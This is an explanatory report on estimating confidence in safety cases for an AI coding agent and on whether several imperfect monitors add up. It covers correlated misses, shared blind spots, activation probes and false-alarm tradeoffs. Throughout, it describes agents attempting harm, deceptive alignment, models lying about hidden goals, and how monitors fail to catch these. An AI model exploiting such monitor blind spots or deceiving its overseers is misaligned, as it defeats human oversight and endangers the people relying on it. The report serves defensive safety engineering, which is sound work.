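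In the early 1990s, British regulators had to license the Sizewell B nuclear reactor, which relied on software to shut it down in an emergency. The software was supposed to fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence justified enough confidence in that figure. A review then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough for the plant as a whole, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. The regulators accepted the new figure. Bishop and colleagues recall that some of the reasoning seemed to be that being fairly confident in 1 in 10,000 made it possible to treat 1 in 1,000 as certain.

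To find out when such reasoning is justified, they considered an expert who is willing to say only one thing, that the probability of failure is at most y, with confidence 1 − x. The worst situation that fits this statement is one in which the system fails with probability exactly y if the claim is true, and always fails if the claim is false. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most

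(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

With 95% confidence in a failure probability of 0.001, this gives 0.05 + 0.001 − 0.00005, or about 0.051. That is about 51 times the claimed probability, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% doubt. If the expert claimed a failure probability ten times lower with the same confidence, the result would fall only to 0.0501. The reasoning at Sizewell would have needed 99.91% confidence in the figure of 1 in 10,000.

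The top claim in the coding company's safety case has the same form. Suppose the company extends its backups until they cover all but 1 in 1,000 of the things the agent might damage. The chance of an irreversible loss in three months is then about 10 × 0.1 × 0.001, or 0.1%, which is the limit in the top claim. If the company is 95% confident in this figure and can't say how high the risk would be if the figure is wrong, it can only promise that the chance of a loss is at most 5.1%.

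But the company may doubt only the monitor. At worst, the monitor catches nothing, and the chance of a loss is about 1% because the backups still work. The bound then becomes 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 1%, or about 0.15%. So a 5% doubt about one layer adds little to the bound when other layers limit the damage. This bound doesn't hold if the company also doubts its backups or its estimate of how often the agent attempts harm.

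The bound applies to a single attempt, and Bishop and colleagues warn against reusing it for a series. If the company is 95% confident that a monitor misses at most 1 attempt in 1,000, the worst-case chance that it misses the next attempt is 5.1%. Over 100 attempts, the worst-case chance of at least one miss is 14%. This figure assumes that the monitor misses every attempt if it is worse than claimed, which has a 5% chance. If it is as good as claimed, it has at most a 9.5% chance of missing at least one of the 100, provided its misses are independent. Treating the attempts as 100 separate 5.1% risks would make at least one miss almost certain, because it would count the same 5% doubt about the monitor 100 times.

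### How further evidence shrinks the worst case

A single success rules out a system that always fails. Bishop and colleagues use this to improve the bound with Bayes' rule, in an approach that has become known as conservative Bayesian inference. They ask which prior beliefs, among all those that fit the expert's one statement, would give the highest chance of failure after n demands without a failure. The answer again involves only two possibilities. If the claim is true, the failure probability is y, and if it is false, it is some value z. The chance that the next demand fails is

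[(1 − x)(1 − y)ⁿ y + x(1 − z)ⁿ z] / [(1 − x)(1 − y)ⁿ + x(1 − z)ⁿ]

for whichever z makes this largest. That value is high enough to do harm but low enough for the system to have had a fair chance of passing the tests. After one success it is about one half, and after ten it is about 9%.

For an expert who begins with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.0005, the results are:

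| Demands without failure | Worst-case chance that the next one fails |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.05% |
| 1 | 1.33% |
| 10 | 0.23% |
| 50 | 0.088% |
| 1,000 | 0.052% |

The bound improves quickly at first, then levels off just above the 0.05% in the original claim. It can never go below 0.05%, because the worst case puts all the expert's belief in the claim at that upper limit. An expert who thinks the system might be perfect can get a lower bound. If 50 of the same 95 percentage points of confidence are for a system that never fails, the bound after 1,000 demands is 0.019%, and the probability of perfection has risen to at least 64%. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, study how that probability changes with evidence, but only for software simple enough that it could be perfect. The company's monitor doesn't qualify,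 since it has already missed one attempt in ten, but a simple rule that denies the agent access to the backups might.

The quick improvement is also hard to get for a monitor. If the company's 5% doubt is about whether its test attempts resemble real ones, passing more of the same tests doesn't reduce it. Evidence from real attempts would, but the running example has only about ten in three months, and the company might never discover the ones the monitor missed. So the company may stay near the top of the table for a long time.

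### From the parts to the whole

So far the 95% has been a single judgment about a whole claim. Many methods instead ask for confidence in each part of the argument and calculate the rest. Here are some invented figures for the coding company's safety case:

| Component | Confidence |
|---|---|
| The agent seldom attempts harm | 90% |
| The monitor usually stops an attempt | 85% |
| The company can restore most of what the agent could damage | 99% |
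| These conditions will last for three months | 95% |
| Attempts, misses and gaps in the backups do not tend to coincide | 80% |

If the top claim follows from all five components together, confidence in it is at least the probability that all five are true. Under the product rule, multiplying the five figures gives 58%. This is the exact probability if the components are independent, meaning that learning one is true would not change anyone's confidence in the others. If they depend on one another, each figure has to be the confidence in a component given that the previous ones are true.

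The alternative is to add up the doubts, which here are 10%, 15%, 1%, 5% and 20%. They total 51%, so confidence in all five components is at least 49%, because the chance that at least one is false can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. This holds however the components depend on one another, although Barrett and colleagues write that the rule requires independence. Correlation can raise or lower the answer. Confidence in all five is 49% if the doubts never overlap and 80% if the smaller doubts lie entirely within the largest.

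Barrett and colleagues applied both rules to a small part of a safety case about cyber misuse. The claim was that a developer would take its model offline within seven days if a new type of AI-enabled attack appeared. It depended on three steps: detecting the attack within one day, revising the safety case within five, and shutting the model down within one more. The argument had seven components: the evidence for each step, a side claim about each piece of evidence, and a side claim that no time would pass between the steps.

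With made-up confidence values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the seven components, the product rule gave an overall confidence of 0.17. The other rule, which subtracts the total doubt from 1, gave zero because the doubts added up to 1.5. Barrett and colleagues then calculated that, under either rule, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each component to reach 95% overall. They considered this extremely difficult for any of the claims. A full safety case has many more than seven components, and with a hundred, each would need about 99.95%.

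Both rules also penalize thoroughness. If engineers find a hidden assumption and write it down as a side claim, the calculated confidence falls, even though the argument is clearer and the system has not changed. Bloomfield and Rushby, who proposed both rules for Assurance 2.0, now say "we no longer recommend them for general use." In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they choose the calculation according to why a claim has several sub-claims. The old rules still suit some arguments, including the shutdown example, where one failed step is enough to miss the deadline. Separate lines of evidence for the same claim need a different rule, because each can reduce the doubt the others leave.

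When the sub-claims cover different situations, Bloomfield and Rushby take a weighted average. In their example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone, and 10% from everything else, including both together. With confidence of 90%, 95% and 80% in the three sub-claims, the average is 90.5%, compared with 68% under the product rule. The average makes sense if the system will face exactly one of the three situations. But the coding agent could leak a token and delete a database in the same three months. A claim that it will do neither requires both sub-claims to be true, so the average is too high.

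### A panel of language models

All of these calculations need numbers for the lowest claims, and many of those numbers can't be measured by a test. For example, no experiment can show how likely executives are to shut down a profitable model when the rules require it. Barrett and colleagues tried asking a language model for estimates. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. Their panel consisted of 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, each with a role such as economist or policy analyst. The process stopped when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds.

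The researchers first tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, about events after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often such events happened, even though the humans had more recent information. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell which events are more likely than others. If 40 of the 100 events happened, someone who answered 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated.

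Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel how likely eight defeaters of the cyber misuse case were to hold up. Seven of them, including the worries that serious attacks may stay undisclosed and that developers have an incentive not to shut a model down, received estimates between 62% and 73%. The eighth, that models scheme and resist fine-tuning, received 19%. This is also the question that a panel of AI models seems least suited to judge. The estimates varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points over ten runs, so the method is repeatable, though not necessarily accurate. Fifty copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, whatever roles they are given. The seven high estimates are also too close together to establish which doubt is the most serious.

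For deciding which doubt to investigate, Barrett and colleagues propose a score. Defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument, or would force engineers to restructure it, come first, and the rest are ranked by

(probability that the defeater holds up + gain in overall confidence if it does not) / effort to find out

In the shutdown example, one defeater was that new attacks can go undetected for weeks, which scored (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38. The other was that managers under pressure might not follow the shutdown procedure, which scored (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85, so the team should look into detection first. The gain in confidence hardly affects either score because it is much smaller than the probability. A doubt that is very likely to be justified but makes almost no difference would therefore still rank high. Weighting the three terms can correct for this, and Barrett and colleagues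 advise testing how much the weights change the order.

### Shared causes and missing knowledge

The product rule gives the wrong answer when two claims depend on the same thing. A Bayesian network can represent this shared dependence. It is a diagram in which each claim or assumption is a node and arrows show the dependencies. Each node has a table giving its probability for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it.

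Suppose the company is 90% sure that its tests resemble real use. If the tests do, its claims about the agent's attempts and about the monitor are each 95% likely to be true, and if they don't, each is only 30% likely. Each claim is then 88.5% likely on its own, and the product rule would give 78% for both. The network gives 0.9 × 0.95² + 0.1 × 0.3², or 82%. This small difference matters less than the network's other result, which is that confidence in both claims together drops to 9% if the tests turn out not to resemble real use. The drawback is that a network can require many judgments. A claim that depends on seven yes-or-no nodes needs a table of 128 probabilities.

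An ordinary probability also doesn't distinguish evenly balanced evidence from no evidence, because 50% can mean either. Dempster-Shafer theory, which dates from the 1960s and 1970s, lets people leave part of their belief uncommitted. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015) illustrates this with an indicator light. An observer might assign 0.2 to the light being on and 0.5 to its being off, and leave the remaining 0.3 uncommitted.

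Subjective logic, a related method, provides a way to calculate such numbers from test results. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, use these formulas for r results in favor of a claim and s against it:

- belief = r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The 2 sets how quickly uncertainty shrinks as evidence arrives. The expected probability is belief plus a share of the uncertainty, usually half. Here is the claim that a monitor will catch the next harmful attempt, for three different test records:

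| Test record | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 50 caught, 50 missed | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 50% |
| 90 caught, 10 missed | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 89% |

The untested monitor and the one that missed half its tests have the same expected probability, but the company should test the first and repair or replace the second.

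Ordinary probability can record this difference too, if people keep the whole distribution of plausible catch rates and not just the average. Herd and colleagues point out that each set of three numbers corresponds to such a distribution. Subjective logic adds a convenient way to carry the distinction through an argument, with rules for combining claims and for expressing doubt about each step. Guiochet and colleagues don't keep the distinction in their model. They set disbelief to zero because they assume that the evidence in a safety case can't be false. A low figure for uncertainty also doesn't mean that the tests were good, since it would be 0.02 after any hundred tests.

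### Counterexamples from NASA

Working at NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve published proposals in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or related methods, and one used weighted averages. The usual evidence for a method was a single example in which it gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway changed those examples slightly, mostly keeping the original weights and formulas, and found implausible results for nine of the twelve. For the other three, they had no suitable example to start from.

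One of their arguments covered 21 hazards, and the method rated the support for the main safety claim at 0.801. Graydon and Holloway then replaced the good evidence about one hazard with strong evidence that engineers had not eliminated it. The rating fell only to 0.765, because good evidence about the other hazards masked the problem. When they described 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or its evidence, the rating dropped to 0.079.

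In another case they varied how much the analyst trusted the list of hazards to be complete. The method gave 90% confidence that the system was safe when that trust was 99.9%, and still gave 86% when it was 0.1%. A third method could give a very high rating to a hazard log written by one hopelessly incompetent engineer and checked by another, because the rating depended on whether there was information about their competence, not on what that information was.

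The methods had little empirical support. One team compared its formulas with the judgments of 31 master's students, and another asked 21 safety experts whether they thought its method would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody should rely on such methods to approve a critical system until there is strong, direct evidence that they work. Such evidence would show that different analysts get similar results from the same argument, that unimportant changes in wording don't affect the results, and that systems with higher scores have fewer accidents.

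Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their new method is not susceptible to these counterexamples. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers assign numbers only after checking that the argument is logically sound and that every known doubt has an answer, so an argument with an unresolved hazard would not be given numbers. But the arithmetic alone can still mask a hazard. If 20 of 21 equally weighted hazards have 80% confidence and the other has 5%, the weighted average is 76%, almost the same masking effect that Graydon and Holloway found. The product rule avoids masking, since one very low figure pulls down the whole result, but it still depends on how people divide up the hazards. One hazard at 95% becomes 38% if an analyst splits it into 19 and gives each 95%. The reply also does not meet the demand for evidence, because a method can pass every counterexample and still fail to predict accidents.

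### Numbers for finding weak points

Defenders of quantification mostly make more modest claims. Guiochet and colleagues accept that quantification is controversial, but argue that it can be used to find the weak parts of an argument, by varying one input at a time and observing how much the result changes. In slides from NCC Group (2024), Bloomfield says the purpose of the numbers is to explore assessments and trade-offs, "not deliver verdict".

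For example, among the coding company's five components, raising confidence in the backups from 99% to 100% would increase the product from 57.6% to 58.1%, while raising confidence that failures don't coincide from 80% to 95% would increase it to 68%. The company should therefore spend its next month studying how failures coincide rather than rehearsing its backups again. This advice would still hold if every figure in the table were 10% too high, but not if the company had badly overrated its backups compared with everything else. This kind of exercise also can't find a weakness that nobody has included in the argument.

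The level is much harder to defend. Putting 58% confidence into the conservative bound gives a 42% chance of an irreversible loss in three months, which few people who knew the agent would believe. The figure is so high because the calculation assumes the worst case at two steps, first that the top claim is false whenever one component is false, and then that a loss is certain if the top claim is false.

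Most practitioners are skeptical even of the modest uses. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people about how they gain confidence in safety cases. Only one had a positive view of quantitative methods, 13 had a negative view, and five had no clear opinion. Many doubted that anyone could reduce a body of qualitative evidence to a single reliable number. The one supporter had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful estimates for them. No more than two of the 19 named any one of Assurance 2.0, Bayesian networks or Dempster-Shafer theory as a way they gained confidence.

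Much established practice relies on people checking one another's work. After Sizewell B, the British nuclear industry adopted principles that require an independent assessment of the testing and an examination of the finished software by a team independent of the supplier. In Assurance 2.0, an evaluator ends by signing a statement, in words, of whether the system is acceptable, what doubts the evaluator explored, and what evidence could have shown the claim to be false.

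Confidence expressed in words can also be misunderstood. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the failure. They contrast this with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, when managers relied on numerical risk estimates although engineers had serious concerns about seals in cold weather. If a probability matters to the decision, they advise stating it in the claim and arguing for it there.

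The coding company's claim would therefore state the miss rate for attempts to delete a database. Next to the claim, the company would describe any doubts about the tests in words and give a rough number to show how much depends on them. If the acceptable chance of a loss is one in a thousand, 95% confidence in the claim is not enough unless the company can also show what would limit the damage if it were false.

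## When do several imperfect monitors add up?

Adding a second monitor can limit the damage when the first misses something. If each misses 10% of harmful attempts and their misses are independent, the probability that both miss a given attempt is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. The coding company expects ten attempts and has backups that cover all but 1 in 100 targets, so a second monitor would reduce the chance of an irreversible loss from 1% to 0.1%. That is right at the limit in the company's top claim, so the claim fails if the two monitors tend to miss the same attempts.

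This multiplication argument is the usual reason for defense in depth, which is much older than AI monitoring. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, borrow the idea from nuclear power and cybersecurity, where systems are complex, failures can do serious harm and threats are hard to predict. The US nuclear regulator's definition includes "multiple independent and redundant layers of defense", and most of the benefit depends on the layers being independent.

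Ee and colleagues give an example from January 1961, when a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. One of them began its detonation process. The fall disengaged one of its four safety mechanisms, and the breakup made two others useless. Only the fourth, a low-voltage switch, prevented an explosion. Multiplying the failure rates of the four mechanisms would have greatly underestimated the danger, because a single accident disabled three of them.

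### From independence to full overlap

The correlation coefficient φ (phi) measures how far two yes-or-no outcomes occur together. It is 0 if two monitors' misses are independent and 1 if they always miss the same attempts. If both monitors have the miss rate p, then

joint miss rate = p² + φp(1 − p)

The first term comes from the multiplication argument, and the second corrects for overlap. With p = 0.1 and φ = 0.4, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09, or 4.6%. For monitors with different miss rates p₁ and p₂, the formula becomes p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

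For the coding company, the overlap would have these effects:

| φ | Joint miss rate | Share of the first monitor's misses that the second also misses | Chance of an irreversible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10% | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19% | 0.19% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 46% | 0.46% |
| 0.7 | 7.3% | 73% | 0.73% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 1.0% |

Here, a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the joint miss rate, though it would be negligible in many fields. The proportional increase is even larger for better monitors. If each missed only 1% of attempts, the joint miss rate would be 0.01% under independence and about eleven times as high with a φ of 0.1.

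The joint miss rate can't be higher than the lower of the two monitors' miss rates. It can be lower than it would be if the monitors missed things independently, and it is zero if the second monitor catches everything the first misses. But a developer who knows only that each monitor misses 10% can't promise a joint miss rate below 10%.

### One cause, several failures

Reliability engineers often use a different description, the beta-factor model. It assumes that a share β of each layer's failures has a common cause that makes every other layer fail too, while the remaining failures are independent. For n layers that each have the miss rate p,

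joint miss rate ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1 and β = 0.4, two layers both miss about 4.4% of attempts, and three layers all miss 4.02%. Adding more layers can't bring the figure below βp, which is 4%. φ describes only pairs of layers, so it doesn't show this limit.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. The probability that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if they are perfectly correlated. Under the beta-factor model, if only 1% of each technique's failures had a common cause, the joint probability would be about 0.1%, ten million times as high as under independence.

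The common cause of failures may lie outside the monitors. If the coding company's reviewer wrongly dismisses one real alarm in three, the company can't stop more than two thirds of attempts, however many monitors it adds. A second monitor could make things worse by increasing the number of alarms, unless the reviewer takes a task more seriously when two monitors flag it. If 5% of the agent's tasks run on a server without monitoring, every monitor misses the attempts in those tasks.

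### Why separately built layers fail together

A shared reviewer is easy to notice, but layers can also fail together when they share nothing except the problem they have to solve. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out why, for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. They gave each input x a difficulty θ(x), the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on it. Two programs chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs,

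P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is never negative, so the programs fail together at least as often as the multiplication argument implies. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally difficult.

The same reasoning applies to monitors. Suppose 80% of harmful attempts are easy to detect and 20% are hard. Two monitors each miss 0.5% of the easy attempts and 48% of the hard ones, so each misses 10% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, 0.8 × 0.005² + 0.2 × 0.48², or 4.6%, of all attempts get past both, the same as with a φ of 0.4. An attempt that the first monitor misses is probably a hard one, so the second monitor is more likely than usual to miss it too.

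*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of a reference program.

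Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were correct in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with only about 126 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. On two of the cases, eight programs failed together. Four programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when a computer works with limited precision. The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, and the version written by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several.

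Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had studied only one application. They also said that using several versions might still help, though less than independence would suggest. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents, and its results support this second point. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. When three programs voted on each answer, the average number of failures still fell from 387 to 131. Given the programs' individual failure rates, independent failures would have brought that average below one.

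Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, although Knight and Leveson had thought that none of their common faults came from it. For monitors, the specification is the written policy that defines harmful behavior. If the policy doesn't make clear whether an agent may use a login it finds in a configuration file, two good monitors may both fail to flag an agent that does.

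### Methods that differ on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all teams draw on the same range of methods, so what is hard for one is on average hard for the others. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this assumption. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes the difference as one between giving teams a free hand and requiring them to work differently. If methods A and B each have their own difficulty for every input, then

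P(both fail) = pA × pB + covariance of the two difficulties

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, which happens when the inputs that are hard for one monitor tend to be easy for the other. The two monitors then miss fewer attempts together than they would if their misses were independent. Suppose again that each monitor misses 48% of its hard attempts and 0.5% of the rest, but that a different 20% of attempts is hard for each. Each monitor still misses 10% of attempts, but both miss the same attempt only about 0.1% of the time, compared with 1% if their misses were independent.

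Two monitors that use different methods can still miss the same attempts, because an attempt can be hard for both to detect. The developer has to find out whether they do by testing both monitors on the same set of attempts.

### Rules and judges on the same actions

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, October 2026) did this for gates, which check each action an agent proposes before it runs. The test set contained 1,119 labeled actions, including 560 that a gate should block. One of the five gates was a rule layer, a set of 174 text patterns that match dangerous commands. The other four were language models acting as judges.

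The rule layer missed 13.4% of the 560 actions, and one judge missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would be expected to miss 1.4% of the actions, close to the 1.3% (seven actions) that both did miss. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would be expected to both miss 1.1% if their misses were independent, but they both missed 5.2% (29 actions). The correlation between their misses (φ) was about 0.43.

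Combining judges from different companies brought little improvement. A judge from a third vendor, DeepSeek, overlapped with the others about as much as judges from the same vendor overlapped with each other. Yang cites a study by Kim and others in which models from different vendors agreed on most of the cases that both got wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reports that a study by Goel and others found that language models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable.

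To compare such combinations, Yang converts the joint miss rate into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers":

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. The result is the number of independent layers, each with miss rate g, that would produce the same joint miss rate. Two monitors that each miss 10% count as two layers if their joint miss rate is 1%, as 1.34 layers if it is 4.6%, and as one layer if it is 10%. Yang's rule layer and judge counted as 2.06 layers, and the two judges counted as 1.32.

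If the layers have very different miss rates, the measure is above 1 even when they overlap completely, so Yang reports the value for complete overlap, which is the minimum, next to each result. For example, a blocklist of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of the harmful actions. Together, the blocklist and a judge would count as more than 1.8 layers even if the blocklist caught nothing that the judge missed.

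The results also depend on whether actions that a judge sends to a person for review count as caught or missed. One judge sent 47 of the 560 harmful actions for review. Its miss rate was 1.4% if these count as caught and 9.8% if they count as missed, and switching between the two counts reversed five of the study's conclusions. When actions sent for review counted as missed, all four judges together amounted to only 1.65 layers.

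### What a layer adds

A good monitor may add almost nothing to the monitors already in place. Yang measured this by taking each of the four possible groups of three judges and counting how many of the harmful actions missed by the group an extra layer would catch. The totals for the four groups, under the stricter count, were:

| Extra layer | Its own miss rate | Additional catches |
|---|---|---|
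| Rule layer | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rule layer with extra rules for cloud services | 11.1% | 86 |
| Fourth judge | 13.3% | 22 |
| Blocklist of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The rule layer and the fourth judge were about equally accurate, but the rule layer added almost four times as many catches. The extra cloud rules cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth but added no catches, because every group of judges had already caught the actions those rules newly detected. The blocklist was far less accurate than anything else, yet it caught nine actions that a group of judges had missed.

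The coding company can apply this to its own test results. Its monitor missed 10 of 100 attempts, and seven of those were attempts to delete a database. A rule that blocked every database deletion would catch only 10 of the 100 attempts on its own, but adding it to the monitor would reduce the misses from 10 to three. A second model with a 90% catch rate might miss the same seven deletions. The rule would also protect against the losses in the top claim, since the company can't always restore a deleted database.

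### How far the measurement reaches

Yang's tests did not include an opponent that adapted to the gates. Like an average catch rate, φ depends on the test set, so it is weak evidence of how the gates would perform against an agent that looks for an action no layer would stop. An earlier study by Alotaibi and others, which Yang summarizes, used an adaptive opponent. It tested seven chatbot defenses, including text filters and probes of internal signals, and found a φ between 0.30 and 0.75 for each of the fifteen pairs it could measure. All seven defenses depended on the same underlying model, which may explain part of the difference from Yang's results.

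Independence also doesn't make a layer useful. Yang's rule layer missed 52.9% on a set of actions outside the area its rules covered, so even if its misses were fully independent of a judge's, it would have let through about half of what the judge missed.

There is also reason to doubt that the rule layer and the judges were independent. Seven joint misses out of 560 are compatible with a true joint-miss rate from about 0.5% to 2.6%. Yang's planned test for independence failed, so the study detected no correlation but did not show that there was none. All the actions came from the project that had built the rule layer, and its developers had added rules after some of those actions exposed gaps. On another team's test set, where every layer missed most of the harmful commands, the rules and judges were about halfway between full overlap and independence. The judges overlapped more with each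 other than with the rules on that set too, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact numbers.

### Reasoning, actions and internal signals

The coding company could combine a monitor that reads the agent's chain of thought, one that reads its actions and a probe that reads its activations. Each receives different evidence, so their misses should overlap less. But companies often build the first two from the same language model. If that model doesn't recognize a command as dangerous, it may approve both the plan to run the command and the command itself.

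*Agent Behavioral Contracts II (2026)* illustrates how strong the effect of a shared model can be. Two agents running on the same model failed 39.4% and 37.2% of their missions. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together on about 14.6% of missions, but they did so on 36.3%. The agents worked in sequence, so the first agent probably caused some of the second's failures. That can't explain all of the overlap in the study, because two agents with no connection between them also failed together far more often than chance would predict. Using models from different vendors weakened the correlation but did not remove it.

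Ghanem lists what two AI systems can share, including training data, base model, vendor, tools and method of checking. Switching vendors changes some of these, but models from different vendors still learn from much of the same public text. A fixed rule or a formal proof works differently from any language model, but it only helps with the kinds of failure it covers.

A monitor can also share blind spots with the agent it monitors, for example if both learned from the same insecure code. Ghanem proposes to measure this with the ratio

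ρ = monitor's miss rate on the agent's own flaws / monitor's miss rate on flaws from an independent source

If the coding company's monitor misses 10% of the flaws that testers planted and ρ is 2, it misses 20% of the agent's own flaws. Adding monitors from the same model family wouldn't catch many more of them. The broader claim is that AI systems that write, defend and test software will fail together if they share a model. Ghanem presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has yet tested directly for all three roles.

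Activation probes are the strongest candidates for a different kind of monitor. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes (2025)*, simple probes recognized risky conversations about as well as medium-sized language models, using a small fraction of the compute. The study did not establish whether probes could detect anything that a reader of the text could not.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which imperfect monitors can add up. It tests probes that look for signs that a model is saying something it believes to be false. Two models denied having a particular hidden goal. One was telling the truth and the other was lying, but their denials had the same structure, so a monitor that read only the text could not have told them apart. With the cutoff the researchers chose, a probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

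The probes also worked on agents that carried out hidden side tasks. After each step, the researchers asked whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't requested, and had the probe score a "no" answer. With false alarms on 1% of harmless steps, the best probe for one large open model flagged at least 25 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a language model that read the agent's actions. This comparison doesn't give a φ, because it doesn't show whether the two monitors missed the same steps.

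The probes can detect only what the agent believes to be false. Hollinsworth and colleagues also found that a probe flagged only 2% of false denials when a model was in a role in which its hidden goal was inactive, perhaps because in that role it didn't believe it had the goal. Similarly, if a coding agent misreads an instruction and deletes the wrong branch, it believes it is following instructions, so a lie-detecting probe would probably not flag the action, and its chain of thought would look innocent too. An action monitor or a simple rule is more useful there. If an agent deliberately hides a flaw in a thousand lines of code, the probe and the chain-of-thought monitor have a better chance of catching it than the action monitor does. The company therefore needs a separate estimate of the overlap for each hazard.

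### Shared failures before the monitor

Training meant to keep an agent from attempting harm is also a layer of protection. Dung and Mai checked seven alignment techniques, which aim to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, against seven general ways such techniques can fail. Three of the techniques require few extra resources to use with current models: training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and having a weaker system supervise a stronger one. All three are vulnerable to the same five failures, including large jumps in capability and deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developer's goals.

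More varied techniques shared fewer failures. In AI debate, two systems argue before a human judge, and in representation engineering, developers identify and adjust a model's internal signals. Dung and Mai think combining the two would leave only one of the seven failures uncovered, in which a model carries its alignment training over to new situations in dangerous ways. They caution that nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice. Their comparison is theoretical and gives the same weight to likely and unlikely failures.

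Dung and Mai left monitoring out, but deceptive alignment would affect it too. A model that pretends to be aligned might attempt more harm than its tests suggest and also take more care to avoid detection. The number of attempts and the miss rate would then rise together, and a safety case based on separate estimates would understate both.

### False alarms add up too

If the company acts whenever either monitor raises an alarm, the second monitor adds its false alarms to those of the first. If false alarms are independent, two monitors with a 2% false-alarm rate each have a combined rate of almost 4%, and five have a combined rate of 9.6%. Overlap in false alarms is helpful, unlike overlap in missed attempts, because the reviewer has fewer tasks to check when the monitors flag the same harmless ones.

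The company could instead act only when both monitors raise an alarm:

| Rule for acting | Independent errors: misses / false alarms | φ = 0.4 for both kinds of error: misses / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Either monitor raises an alarm | 1% / 4.0% | 4.6% / 3.2% |
| Both monitors raise an alarm | 19% / 0.04% | 15.4% / 0.8% |

Requiring both monitors to raise an alarm nearly eliminates false alarms if their false alarms are independent, but the pair then misses more attempts than either monitor would alone. *From Correlation to Cause (2026)* draws the same distinction after combining a monitor of internal signals with a handwritten rule on a small language task. Accepting an alarm from either monitor helps when they miss different cases, and requiring both helps when they raise false alarms on different cases.

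The second row applies to a chain of monitors in which each stage reads only what the previous stage flagged. OpenAI's detection process, which begins with activation probes, may work this way. Such a chain saves money and reviewers' time, but later stages cannot catch anything the first stage misses.

If the coding company responds to an alarm from either monitor, false alarms over three months would rise from 2,000 to nearly 4,000, or about 60 per working day, assuming the monitors' false alarms are independent. If the φ between their misses is 0.4, the second monitor would catch about half an additional attempt in that time, which means more than 3,600 extra false alarms for each additional catch. The company should also compare the pair with a single monitor whose cutoff is lowered until it has the same 4% false alarm rate. The single monitor is the better choice if it then catches more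 than the pair's 95.4% of attempts.

### Testing the layers together

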